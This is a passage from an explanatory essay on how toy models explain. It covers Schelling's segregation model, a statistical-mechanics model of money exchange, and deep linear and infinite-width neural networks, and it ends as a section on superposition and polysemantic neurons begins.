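| The plus sign at the left end moves one place right | 0 + + 0 + 0 + 0 |
| The zero at the left end moves two places right | + + 0 0 + 0 + 0 |
| The plus sign in fifth place moves one place right | + + 0 0 0 + + 0 |
| The zero at the right end moves two places left | + + 0 0 0 0 + + |

Every symbol now has enough neighbours like it. On average, 75% of a symbol's neighbours are like it, though none required more than a third. In a random row of four plus signs and four zeros, the average would be about 43%. The row + + 0 0 + + 0 0 would also have met every symbol's requirement, with an average of 62.5%, but the moves did not produce it.

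Discontent can also spread across the board. Muldoon, Smith and Weisberg (2010), in *Segregation That No One Seeks*, describe how a content agent can become discontented when a neighbour leaves or a new one arrives, so that a few early moves set off many others. Some fully mixed arrangements would satisfy everyone, but they are rare, and agents almost never reach one by moving.

Schelling concluded that a city can become segregated even if its residents are not strongly prejudiced and would prefer to live in a mixed city.

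### Why the idealizations lack a justification

Schelling's agents know the colour of everyone around them and can move whenever they like. Income and education make no difference to where they live. Unlike the residents of Chicago and Detroit, they start at random places. The philosopher Uskali Mäki adds that the model excludes collective action, forceful zoning and large differences in price, and makes all locations identical. Reutlinger and colleagues argue that none of the three usual ways of justifying idealizations clearly works for these assumptions.

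McMullin's strategy fails because researchers have no theory to guide them in replacing the false assumptions. Sociologists have no law for adding income to the checkerboard, whereas astronomers could use Newton's law to add Jupiter. Richer agents might outbid poorer ones for the same square, or prices might change with the mix of residents, or both. Researchers can test each possibility against data, but they have no prior reason to trust one version over another.

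Minimalism applies only if the factors that Schelling left out are irrelevant to segregation, and some of them probably aren't. If one group is poorer on average and housing costs vary from district to district, the groups will tend to live apart even if nobody cares about their neighbours' colour. Information may matter too, since residents can't react to a change in their neighbourhood that they don't know about.

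Dispositionalists would treat the model as a description of what mild preferences tend to produce when nothing interferes. Other causes nearly always do interfere, and Reutlinger and colleagues object that nobody knows the laws by which the different causes of segregation combine. Preferences and discrimination may not add up the way gravity and air resistance do for a falling leaf. If landlords in a district refuse all black tenants, its white residents never face the situation in which their preferences would make them move. Discrimination then prevents the preferences from having any effect, but the district is still segregated.

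### Nguyen's reply and the word "because"

In *It's not a game* (2019), James Nguyen argues that a model can represent its target accurately without resembling it. On his view, a toy model can be as accurate as a complex one if scientists interpret it properly, and its greater generality makes up for its lower precision. He translates Schelling's result into the claim that a city whose residents have weak preferences about their neighbours' skin colour is susceptible to segregation, rather than applying the result literally to Chicago.

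A smoker is susceptible to lung cancer even if he never develops it. Similarly, if Nguyen is right, scientists can know that the claim about cities is true without knowing how preferences combine with prices or discrimination. He can therefore think it plausible that the model explains how-actually, despite the lack of laws for how these factors combine.

Verreault-Julien agrees that the susceptibility is real, but he would attribute it to the preferences rather than the city. In his notation, p here is the fact that a city is segregated, and q is the fact that mild preferences for similar neighbours are disposed to produce segregation.

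Census data can establish p, and Schelling's model gives good reason to believe q, but neither establishes the how-actually explanation, "p because q". Verreault-Julien therefore takes the model to support only ◇(p because q), or "possibly, p because q". This how-possibly explanation is unusual because the phenomenon and the disposition are both actual, while the connection between them is merely possible.

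He tests the stronger claim by asking whether cities would still be segregated if their residents did not have mild preferences for similar neighbours. He thinks they would be, and gives two kinds of evidence. Surveys suggest that many people have stronger preferences. William Clark concluded in 1992 that people's unwillingness to live in areas without a large share of their own race was a significant cause of segregation in American neighbourhoods. Other researchers, including Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton, attribute segregation to housing discrimination instead.

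Clark's finding counts against mild preferences, but it supports a closely related explanation in which stronger preferences cause segregation. Researchers on the other side cite some of the same surveys to show that Americans tolerate more mixing than their cities have. The test can also miss real causes when there is more than one. If discrimination and preferences would each have segregated a city on their own, removing either one would have left it segregated, so by this test neither would explain the segregation.

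Verreault-Julien recognises that segregation may have several sufficient causes. He quotes Mark Fossett, who has argued that preferences can produce segregation but says that the data needed to separate their effect from that of discrimination do not exist. Verreault-Julien's more cautious conclusion is that "p because q" is either false or cannot currently be established, and the evidence supports no stronger claim.

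To establish that Schelling's mechanism caused segregation in a particular city, researchers would need evidence that better mathematics could not supply. They would need to know what mix of neighbours made households leave, and whether the households that moved in had been free to live elsewhere. They would also need a comparison that separates the causes, such as similar cities in which discrimination ended at different times.

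### What robustness shows

Reutlinger and colleagues mention a possible minimalist defence of Schelling's model, which is that if its result survives many changes to its assumptions, those assumptions don't matter. The result is robust in many respects. *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (2025) compares 54 variants of the rules and finds only three classes of behaviour, which differ in the number of phase transitions.

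Deter and Sayama report earlier findings that segregation decreases when agents differ in their preferences. According to Verreault-Julien, Schelling's result is also sensitive to whether agents have a sharp threshold or preferences that change gradually with the mix of neighbours. In the 2025 comparison, a high, sharp threshold makes satisfactory places so rare that the agents fail to coordinate. More demanding agents may therefore sort themselves less successfully than tolerant ones.

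Muldoon and colleagues tried to make segregation as difficult as possible by giving their agents the opposite preference. They placed 498 agents, 166 of each of three kinds, on a 35-by-35 grid whose opposite edges were joined. Each agent could see everyone within a certain distance and was content only if its own kind made up less than a third of the agents it saw. A discontented agent walked between one and ten steps in a random direction and settled there if the square was free. The researchers ran the model 100 times for each viewing distance and compared the outcomes with random arrangements.

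Agents who could see five or more squares usually ended up in clusters of their own kind. Agents with a view of eight squares, for example, were significantly segregated at every scale up to about 5.5 squares. For most distances, about three quarters of the final arrangements were segregated, while the rest showed essentially no segregation.

This is possible because an agent cares about everyone it can see, not only those next to it. Up to 197 agents fit within eight squares of it but only 49 within four, so even if all 49 are of its own kind, they can still be a minority of the 197. Agents who stand close together also see nearly the same surroundings, so a place near a contented agent is likely to suit others of its kind, and they gather there. The clusters disappear if the agents can see only their closest neighbours, because there is then no room for a cluster within a larger mixed area.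 If they can see the whole grid, no kind is ever in the minority, and the agents never settle.

Schelling's agents move away from neighbours who differ from them, whereas these agents cluster because they have similar information. Muldoon and colleagues conclude that many different motives can produce the same pattern, and that such extreme robustness makes it harder to find the actual cause. They would learn more from a fragile model, because if a pattern appeared only under a narrow set of realistic assumptions, finding it in a city would be good evidence that those assumptions held there.

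Robustness has the opposite effect in the Ising model because the features that explain a magnet's critical exponents, the number of dimensions and the kind of order, must stay fixed. Physicists can change many other details of the magnet without changing the exponents. In models of segregation, by contrast, the pattern survives a change in the very preference that was supposed to explain it.

Simulated agents may also be a poor guide to people. In an experiment described in The Conversation, researchers had students in 20 high-school classrooms play versions of Schelling's model as a game. Players who earned points for having similar neighbours became segregated, as the model predicts. Players who earned points for having different neighbours, or a diverse neighbourhood, did not, although simulations had suggested they might. The students often failed to choose the best available place,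 and these small departures from the simulated rules were enough to change the outcome. The experiment tests whether people's behaviour produces the same patterns as the agents' rules, though a classroom game is very different from a housing market.

### Whether a possibility teaches anything

Schelling's model is relevant to the belief that only strong prejudice could have segregated Chicago, even if nobody knows what actually did. Reutlinger and colleagues call this the modal function of a toy model, which is to help scientists find out what is possible and what is necessary. In *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally*, Grüne-Yanoff (2013) defends the value of models that refer to merely possible processes and distinguishes five ways of learning from them. He argues that social scientists learned from Schelling's model that a connection they had thought necessary was only contingent.

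This argument works only if the model describes a possible city, not just a possible arrangement of coins on a board. The economist Robert Sugden proposed that scientists can judge this by whether the model's world is credible in the way a realistic novel is. In Grüne-Yanoff's development of the idea, a credible model may contain many assumptions that are false of the actual world, but they must fit together, and what happens in the model must be plausible given those assumptions.

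Sjölin Wirling (2021) objects in *Is credibility a guide to possibility?* that impossible stories can also be credible in this sense. In Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report*, people who can foresee the future help the police arrest others for crimes they have not yet committed. The story's coherence is not evidence that anyone could foresee crimes. Readers reject the possibility because of what they know about the world. Users of a toy model also need background knowledge, and if the model is autonomous, they cannot get it from a framework theory.

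The kind of possibility also matters. The relevant question is whether mild preferences could segregate a city given how people and housing markets work. Philosophers have not said exactly what this kind of possibility is, and the social sciences have few strict laws that could define it. Schelling's result is compatible with the laws of physics, but nobody had claimed that physics makes prejudice necessary for segregation. Sjölin Wirling compares this to showing that faster-than-light travel is possible in some very broad sense, which would not refute a physicist who says that the laws of nature forbid it.

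Roberto Fumagalli is more sceptical, arguing in *No Learning from Minimal Models* (2015) that such models teach nothing about real targets unless scientists add information or assumptions about those targets. This seems right, but the added information need not be a complete theory of the phenomenon. For Schelling's model, it may be enough to know that some people care who their neighbours are and that some of them move for this reason. A researcher who knows this can use the model to see why a segregated map is not direct evidence of strongly prejudiced residents. Grüne-Yanoff can count this as learning because it changes what the researcher should conclude from the map, although the researcher had to know something about people first, as Fumagalli argues.

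### Trading money like gas molecules

Drăgulescu and Yakovenko (2000), in *Statistical mechanics of money*, treat people like the molecules of a gas, which exchange energy when they collide. Each agent has an amount of money, which cannot be negative, and no other properties, such as preferences, plans or skills. The number of agents and the total amount of money stay constant.

In the version that Reutlinger and colleagues discuss, two randomly chosen agents pool their money and split it at random. If they have mᵢ and mⱼ, then after the exchange they have

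mᵢ′ = ε(mᵢ + mⱼ) and mⱼ′ = (1 − ε)(mᵢ + mⱼ)

where ε is a random number between 0 and 1. For example, if agents with 80 and 40 meet and ε is 0.25, they leave with 30 and 90. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko's own simulations used slightly different rules, in which a random loser pays a random winner and the trade does not take place if the loser can't afford it. They tried several ways of setting the payment, and the final distribution was always the same.

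Suppose that everyone starts with 100. According to *Statistical mechanics approach to the probability distribution of money* (2010), the distribution first spreads out into a symmetric bell curve. Then agents begin to accumulate near zero, because nobody can go below it, and the distribution settles into the exponential form

P(m) = (1/T) e^(−m/T)

where T is the average amount of money per agent. It corresponds to temperature in a gas.

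A small case shows why low amounts are the most common. Three agents can divide three coins in ten ways. A given agent has no coins in four of them, one coin in three, two coins in two, and all three coins in one. The more coins one agent has, the fewer ways the others can share the rest. If agents pass single coins to each other at random, all the divisions become equally likely in the long run, so in a large population the probability that an agent has an amount m falls exponentially with m.

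It is also possible to check that pooling and splitting leaves the exponential distribution unchanged. The probability that two independent agents have mᵢ and mⱼ is proportional to

e^(−mᵢ/T) × e^(−mⱼ/T) = e^(−(mᵢ + mⱼ)/T)

which depends only on their total. For a given total, every division between the two is therefore equally likely before they trade. A random split makes every division equally likely afterwards, so nothing changes on average.

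The share of agents with more than m is e^(−m/T). If the average is 100, about 37% of agents have more than the average and about 5% have more than 300. That 5% holds about a fifth of all the money, while half of the agents have less than 69. All of the agents started with the same amount and followed the same impartial rule. Much like Schelling's model, this one shows what is possible. Considerable inequality can arise without any differences in talent, effort or inheritance, but the model is not evidence that actual inequality comes from luck.

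### Which assumptions matter

Drăgulescu and Yakovenko suggest that any conserved quantity in a large system should follow an exponential distribution. In one example they mention from outside the physics of heat, experimenters press down on beads in a cylinder. Each layer carries the same total force, and the force on individual beads follows an exponential distribution. They argue that money is conserved too, because ordinary people can pass it on but can't make it.

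They also show that conservation is not enough and that the trades must be reversible too. Suppose the loser always pays a third of what he has. If two agents have 90 each, one trade leaves them with 60 and 120. If the richer agent loses the next trade, he pays 40, and they have 100 and 80 rather than the 90 each they started with. With this rule, the distribution is no longer exponential.

Reutlinger and colleagues suspect that three of the model's idealizations make a difference, which would rule out a minimalist justification. These are the restriction to trades between two agents, the conservation of money, and the assumption that agents put all their money into each trade. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko have some evidence that the restriction to pairs is harmless, at least when money is conserved. They simulated firms that borrowed capital, paid 20 workers and sold goods to 10 customers, and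 the distribution was still exponential. But this evidence comes from another simple model, so it does not justify the assumption for an actual economy.

There is also some confusion about the model's target. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko say explicitly that their claim is about money, not wealth, which also includes houses and shares that people can produce, destroy or revalue. They admit that statistics on money in this sense are hard to find. Reutlinger and colleagues treat the model as one of incomes, for which there are plenty of data. According to *Colloquium* (2009), a review by Yakovenko and the economist J. Barkley Rosser, economic data show an exponential distribution for most of the population. But income is what a person receives over a period, while the model describes what a person has at one moment, so a match between the two curves is weak evidence that random exchange produces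 either.

### Savings and the rich

The money model captures only the exponential part of the pattern in incomes, although Reutlinger and colleagues describe that pattern as exponential with a power-law tail and write that the model captures it. In a power law, the share of people above m falls as 1/m^α for some positive number α, which is much slower than an exponential decline. In the money model, with an average of 100, about one agent in 22,000 has more than 1,000, and only about one in 485 million has more than 2,000. Under a power law with an α of 2, doubling the amount would reduce the share only to a quarter. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot noticed the problem in 1960. He considered the analogy between trading and colliding molecules, but abandoned it because it does not produce the power law that Vilfredo Pareto had found among the rich.

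Other researchers made the model more realistic by letting agents save. Each agent keeps a fraction λ of its money and puts only the rest into the pool:

mᵢ′ = λmᵢ + ε(1 − λ)(mᵢ + mⱼ)

When every agent saves the same fraction λ of its money, few agents have almost nothing, and the most common amount is no longer zero. In a large population, the standard deviation is √((1 − λ)/(1 + 2λ)) times the average. If the average is 100, saving half reduces the standard deviation from 100 to 50. Reutlinger and colleagues report that a savings variant fits income data better than the original model.

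A common savings rate improves the fit only for people with low and middle incomes. The upper end of the distribution still falls exponentially, and because inequality is lower overall, very rich agents are even rarer than in the model without saving. Modellers have to give agents different savings rates to get a power-law tail.

The reason is simple. On average, two traders each take half of what they put into the pool together. An agent's money can therefore stay steady in the long run only if the agent puts in as much, on average, as its partners do. If c is this average stake, then

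(1 − λᵢ) × (average money of agent i) = c

and the agent's average money is c/(1 − λᵢ). An agent that saves 90% has 10c on average, and one that saves 99% has 100c. If the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of agents whose average is above m is c/m, which is a power law with an α of 1.

This sequence of models illustrates what Reutlinger and colleagues call the heuristic function of how-possibly understanding. Researchers could improve the original model by looking at where it failed. But a good fit does not make the result a how-actually explanation. The power-law tail depends on some agents saving almost everything, and researchers would have to check whether rich people actually behave this way. As with segregation, several mechanisms can also produce the same pattern. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko mention that random multiplication of wealth, for instance through changing prices,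 can produce a power-law distribution without any exchange of this kind.

### Learning with simple models

Toy models are also used for teaching. A student can run Schelling's model with two kinds of coins and see within minutes how individual choices produce a result nobody intended. Reutlinger and colleagues point out that practice has a different purpose for the two sorts of toy model. Students who calculate the orbit of a single planet are learning Newtonian mechanics, which they will later apply to harder problems. Students who work with an autonomous model are not preparing to use such a theory, but they become skilled enough with the model to explore other possibilities or build a better version.

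A student who has understood the original money model can predict what happens when agents can borrow. Suppose that agents have 1,000 on average and may now borrow up to 800. The lowest possible balance falls from zero to −800, so the average agent is 1,800 above the minimum instead of 1,000. The distribution should still be exponential, but with a T of 1,800, so debt should increase inequality. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko's simulation gave this result.

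## Linear and infinitely wide neural networks

Unlike social scientists who model segregation, machine learning researchers know the exact rule by which a neural network changes during training, because they wrote it. But they usually can't work out what the rule will do to a network with millions of weights. They can for two toy models. A deep linear network leaves out the nonlinear function f that a layer normally applies to its results. An infinitely wide network keeps f but has infinitely many neurons in each hidden layer (a layer between input and output). A neuron is one entry in the list of numbers that a layer computes.

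### Training a network without its nonlinearity

A deep linear network with two layers computes y = W₂W₁x. Like a single layer, it can learn only linear relations between input and output, but its training is nonlinear because the gradient for each weight matrix contains the other matrix as a factor. Each layer therefore learns slowly while the other layer's weights are small, and faster as they grow.

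Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the equations of this process by splitting the task into modes. A mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two go together in the training data. The strengths are the singular values of the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. If the data list living things and their properties, for example, the strongest mode might separate plants from animals, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

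For one mode, let a be the weight from the input pattern to the hidden layer, and b the weight from the hidden layer to the output pattern. The network behaves as if the mode's strength were u = ab, and training has to bring u from near zero up to s. If the steps are very small, gradient descent changes the two weights according to

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ is 1/η, the inverse of the step size. If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and u obeys

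τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The same equation describes a population that grows until it runs short of food. Its solution, starting from u₀, is

u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

At first u grows exponentially, but from such a small value that the network's output hardly changes. Then u rises steeply and levels off near s, so the curve is S-shaped. u reaches s/2 at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1). From u₀ = 0.001, a mode with s = 3 is half learned at about 1.33τ, and a mode with s = 1 at about 3.45τ. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the progress of a one-layer network whose weight w starts at zero and obeys τ dw/dt = s − w.

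| Time | Two layers, s = 3 | Two layers, s = 1 | One layer, any s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1τ | 12% | 0.7% | 63% |
| 2τ | 98% | 5% | 86% |
| 3τ | 100% | 29% | 95% |
| 4τ | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| 5τ | 100% | 96% | 99% |

With one layer, every mode is half learned at 0.69τ, whatever its strength. The strong mode is learned first only when there are two layers, because each layer's growth speeds up the other's. Smaller starting weights delay learning. From u₀ = 0.000001, the strong mode is half learned at about 2.49τ and the weak one at about 6.91τ, and the loss drops twice with a plateau in between.

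This solution assumes that the loss is the squared error and that the inputs are whitened, meaning that their components are uncorrelated and vary equally. It also assumes that each mode starts with its own direction in the hidden layer, so that the modes don't compete for the same neurons. Random starting weights don't meet this last condition exactly, but in simulations by Saxe and colleagues, linear networks that started from small random weights followed the predicted curves well.

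### Putting the nonlinearity back

Saxe and colleagues also trained a nonlinear network, with the S-shaped function tanh as f, to learn 1,000 properties of each of 32 items. They generated the properties from a branching tree, much as species inherit traits from common ancestors. The network's learning curves were reasonably close to the formula's, but Saxe and colleagues warned that this match was likely to depend on the problem.

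The agreement early in training arises because a smooth function such as tanh is almost a straight line near zero, and while the weights are small, it receives only numbers near zero. Rawal and DeWeese (2026) used this in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* to prove that deep networks with smooth functions leave their first plateau on the same kind of schedule as linear ones. The delay depends on how many layers start with weights of a small size ε. It grows as ln(1/ε) with two such layers and as 1/ε^(r−2) with r ≥ 3. Making ε ten times smaller adds a fixed amount to the delay if two layers start small, but multiplies it by about 100 if four do.

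Researchers can use this calculation, like the estimate of Jupiter's pull on the Earth, to judge when they can safely ignore what the model omits. But it applies only while the weights are small. Rawal and DeWeese also find that in a network with a single output, several nonlinear features of the task leave the first plateau together. A linear network with one output has only one mode, so the linear theory correctly predicts a single departure. But that mode blends several features, and the theory can't predict how the nonlinear network will later separate them.

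The proof does not cover ReLU, the popular function that replaces negative numbers with zero, because ReLU has a corner at zero. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves a related result. Along the best route away from the first plateau, a single direction dominates the weights of the networks' deeper layers.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, offer an account of the later plateaus. In many networks, a neuron whose weights are all zero gets no gradient and stays unused. A wide network with one active neuron therefore trains like a network with only one neuron, and it slows down near the best solution one neuron can provide. This point is a saddle, where the loss is flat but decreases in some directions. The other neurons' weights are never exactly zero,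 so they grow slowly until a second neuron becomes active and the loss drops again. In this way, ReLU networks learn functions with more and more bends, and simplified attention models start using their attention heads one at a time.

However, the stages come from the data in linear networks and from the starting weights in the simplified attention models. A linear network learns two modes of equal strength together, whereas in the attention models a head that happens to start ahead outgrows the others. A loss curve that falls in steps is therefore weak evidence for the mechanism in the equation for u, just as a segregated map is weak evidence for mild preferences. With other starting weights, the same networks can learn without plateaus.

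In *Position*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) want researchers to exhaust what linear networks can explain before they turn to nonlinear functions. They compare this with the way physicists model a cow as a sphere. Their most striking case concerns abilities that appear suddenly as a language model gets more data or more weights. In a small-scale version, a two-layer ReLU network learned many skills, some of which came up much more often than others. Each skill was to tell whether certain entries of the input contained an odd number of ones. A linear model fitted only to the first skill's learning curve also matched the later skills' curves. Because its builders had supplied each skill ready-made, whereas the ReLU network had to construct them, the linear model explains when the network learns a skill but not how the network computes it.

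Linear networks also offer an explanation of neural collapse. In the last hidden layer of a trained image classifier, the activations for all pictures of one class bunch together, so that ten classes occupy only about ten directions in a much larger space. Nam and colleagues argue informally that this happens because layers with small starting weights learn only the directions that the labels require. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, cite another explanation, which derives the same arrangement from the usual loss for classifiers and a small penalty on large weights. Both may be correct how-possibly explanations. To choose between them for a particular classifier, researchers would need to vary the starting weights and the penalty separately.

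For larger networks, most of the evidence concerns the general order of learning. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) reviews findings that networks first learn the differences between class averages, then correlations between pairs of inputs, and only later more complicated statistics. Language models learn early on to predict a token from the one before it. The paper cautions that networks may actually favour the most frequent patterns, which in natural data may tend to be the simple ones.

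### When the optimizer changes the order

The equation for u assumes plain gradient descent, but developers of large models often use other methods. One is Muon, which DeepSeek used to train its V4 model, according to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026). Muon adjusts each update so that the weights move equally far in every direction in which the gradient is not zero. In a two-layer linear network, a simplified version of Muon learns all the modes at the same speed and finishes each in a time proportional to √s, so the weakest modes finish first. A mode with s = 1 takes about 58% as long as a mode with s = 3.

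Dragutinović and colleagues tested whether this carries over to a nonlinear network that reads handwritten digits. They added one bright pixel to every training image, and its position indicated the correct digit. The network relied on the digit's shape alone for longer under gradient descent than under Muon, where it began to use both clues early. Gradient descent therefore did better at first on digits without the pixel. Muon did better when the researchers made the pixel brighter. This fits the theory, because the pixel was now the stronger clue and gradient descent favoured it.

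The order can also affect what a network finally learns. In another test, a linear network translated between seven input formats and seven output formats, but saw only 14 of the 49 combinations in training. Gradient descent found a shared solution that also worked for the other 35. The simplified Muon fitted the training combinations perfectly but failed on the rest. Assuming plain gradient descent therefore makes a difference to what the network learns, so minimalism cannot justify this idealization for models trained in other ways.

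### Making the layers infinitely wide

The other toy model keeps the nonlinear function and simplifies the way the output depends on the weights. Let y(x, θ) be the network's output for input x when its weights are θ, and let θ₀ be the starting weights. For weights close to θ₀,

y(x, θ) ≈ y(x, θ₀) + ∇y(x, θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where ∇y is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is linear in the weights but can still be highly nonlinear in x, which is the reverse of a deep linear network.

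The approximation is good only if the weights stay close to their starting values, as they do in a very wide network. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of n neurons, and it adds up their contributions and divides by √n so that the output at the start of training doesn't grow with n. With 10,000 neurons, a typical weight need only move by about 0.01. Each such movement changes the output by about 0.0001, but 10,000 of these changes can add up to 1. As n grows, the individual movements shrink towards zero while their total effect stays the same.

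Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, described the training of such networks with a function of two inputs,

K(x, x′) = ∇y(x, θ) · ∇y(x′, θ)

which they named the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much a training step that corrects the output for x′ also changes the output for x. If eᵢ is the current error on training example xᵢ, then

dy(x)/dt = −η Σ K(x, xᵢ) eᵢ

with the sum running over the training examples. In an ordinary network K changes during training, which makes the equation hard to solve. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the limit of infinite width K is no longer random at the start and stays constant afterwards. The errors then separate into independent patterns, each of which shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where λ is a fixed number (an eigenvalue of the kernel). Patterns with λ equal to 3 and 1 lose half their error after 0.23/η and 0.69/η. The stronger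 pattern is faster here too, but both start to improve at once, and there is no plateau.

In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019), Lee, Xiao and colleagues compared finite networks with their linear approximations and found excellent agreement, even for a wide version of a design used in practice to recognise images. Researchers can also use the kernel to calculate how well a linearized network will do on new data. Simon and colleagues mention recent evidence that language models are nearly in this linear regime during fine-tuning, further training that adapts an already trained model to a particular task.

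### What the kernel leaves out

The small weight changes that make the model solvable also keep its hidden activations almost exactly as they were before training, so an infinitely wide network of this kind never learns internal features that suit its data. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) call this a "fatal weakness" of the theory as a model of practical networks. Their example is Word2Vec, a method that gives each word a vector so that similar words have similar vectors. In the kernel limit, the vectors for American cities and states remained essentially random.

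The difference also appears in performance. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained networks to tell dogs from horses in computer-generated pictures and measured how fast the error fell as they added training pictures. The ordinary network's error fell in proportion to the number of pictures to the power −0.307, and its infinite-width kernel's to the power −0.213. Ten times as many pictures would therefore cut the network's error by about half, but the kernel's by only about 39%. Increasing the width from 16 to 1,024 had little effect on the network's exponent. With a fixed number of pictures, the error of very wide networks eventually rose towards the kernel's as they became wider.

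Infinite width is a less safe idealization than the infinite lattice of the Ising model, because the mathematics requires layers much wider than the number of training examples, and practical networks usually have far more examples than neurons in a layer. The kernel cannot explain how a network learns features, but it may still give a how-actually explanation of a network whose weights barely move from their starting values. Researchers can check whether a network meets this condition by measuring its weights.

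### A second limit in which features change

The frozen features come from dividing the output by √n, not from infinite width alone. In a network of 10,000 neurons, dividing by n instead multiplies each neuron's contribution by 0.0001 rather than 0.01, so a typical weight has to move by about 1 rather than 0.01 to produce the same total change in the output. Training therefore changes how the neurons respond to a given input. Dividing by n also requires a larger step size, and it makes the output of an infinitely wide network start at exactly zero.

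Yang and Hu extended the idea to networks of any depth. They considered a family of rules for how the starting weights and the step size depend on n. They proved that, except under rules where training blows up or changes nothing, either the features change in the limit or the network follows a fixed kernel, but not both. In the limit with changing features, Word2Vec separated cities from states. This limit also beat both the kernel and finite networks on word analogies and on recognising handwritten characters from a few examples. The finite networks came closer to it as they got wider.

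This is de-idealization in McMullin's sense, but guided by mathematics rather than by Newton's law of gravitation, as it was for the astronomers. The analysis showed why the features were frozen, which exponent to change and what effect the change would have. The change removed only one false assumption, since the layers are still infinitely wide, and it means that no fixed kernel gives the outcome in a single formula. It is also useful in practice, because when developers scale a network in this way, the best step size for a narrow model is nearly the best one for a wide model. They can therefore tune the narrow model, which takes less compute, and reuse the setting for the wide one.

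The second limit describes finite networks better on some tasks than on others. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) finds that wide networks of different widths make the same predictions throughout training on a simple image task, but that their predictions diverge on harder tasks, including language modelling. Averaging the outputs of several networks removes the random part of this difference, but even an average of narrow networks does worse than one wide network.

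The *Discretization Hypothesis*, as Simon and colleagues call it, is that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, as a weather forecast on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. They say it would be false if finite size brought some general benefit that nothing else could provide. Moderately wide networks have been found to beat the kernel, but this advantage probably doesn't depend on finite size, because infinitely wide networks in the second limit also learn features.

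### Whether deep learning has a framework theory

Reutlinger and colleagues' distinction between embedded and autonomous toy models can, with some interpretation, be extended to neural networks. The obvious candidate for a framework theory is the mathematics of training. Gradient descent would correspond to Newton's laws of motion, and a researcher would build a particular model by specifying the layers, data, loss and starting weights. A deep linear network then counts as embedded because its training follows gradient descent exactly. Simon and colleagues likewise refer to the "equations of motion" of deep learning and point out that nothing about the process is hidden.

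But a framework theory is useful to a modeller mainly because it can justify idealizations, as Newtonian mechanics does for astronomers who use the one-planet model. Researchers who put the nonlinear function back into a linear network still know the equations, but they generally can't solve them, so they train the network and see what happens. The equations also contain the whole training set. Astronomers need only a few masses, positions and velocities, but nobody has a simple description of the text a language model learns from.

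It is also odd to call gradient descent well confirmed. A network follows gradient descent because somebody programmed it to, whereas Newton's laws could have been false and were supported by observations. General claims about what training produces do need evidence. One example is the claim that networks learn strong modes first, and the experiments with Muon show how such a claim can fail when the training method changes.

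It seems that these models are embedded in the logical sense, but that the embedding justifies their idealizations only in certain regimes. Two such regimes are the first plateau of a network with small weights and a smooth function, and the training of a network whose weights hardly move. In these regimes, the models can give how-actually understanding. When applied to the later training of a large language model, they give only how-possibly understanding until someone shows that the same mechanism is at work.

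Deep linear networks also differ from the one-planet model because a linear network on a computer is itself a neural network, although an unusually simple one, while a set of equations for a planet is not a planet. Experiments on linear networks are therefore direct observations of the kind of thing researchers want to understand, much as experiments on yeast are observations of living cells. This makes it certain that some networks learn in stages for the reason that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli gave. Whether a given larger network does so is a separate question, just as findings about yeast may not hold for human cells.

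### The case for a "learning mechanics"

Simon and colleagues argue that the missing theory is on its way, and propose to call it learning mechanics. They base their case on five developments:

- solvable models such as deep linear networks, which they compare to the hydrogen atom and the Ising model;
- informative limits such as infinite width;
- simple empirical laws, for example that a network's loss falls as a power of its size and of the amount of data;
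- a growing understanding of training settings such as the step size;
- similarities between networks that differ in design and data.

They expect the theory to describe overall quantities, such as the loss, rather than the path of each weight, as statistical mechanics does for a gas.

They answer the objection that researchers have looked for such a theory for decades by saying that large networks are recent and show new regularities for theorists to explain, and that experiments are easy to run. They concede that first-principles theory is still far from explaining large language models, but they think partial theories can be useful in the meantime, as the method for transferring step sizes already is.

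A deep linear network is nonlinear only in its weights and a linearized network only in its inputs, while real networks are nonlinear in both. Researchers have solved several toy models with both kinds of nonlinearity, but only by making special assumptions, such as that the inputs follow a bell curve or that f squares its input. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that each of these models captures only part of the behaviour and that "no unified framework has emerged". They also propose that the decisive test for any theory of the power laws is whether it can predict the exponents from the data and the network's design before anyone measures them. No theory can yet do this reliably across realistic cases.

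## How a small network stores more features than it has dimensions

A linear network with m numbers in its hidden layer can recover at most m independent features of its input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that adding one ReLU to the output removes this limit if each feature is rare. They built their model to find out why many neurons in trained networks respond to several unrelated things.

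### Neurons with several meanings

InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that the neuron does not detect something cats and cars have in common. Images generated to activate it strongly show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they occur in language models too. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions a 2020 study of a small language model whose neurons responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

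Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them may stand for any of 25 connections.

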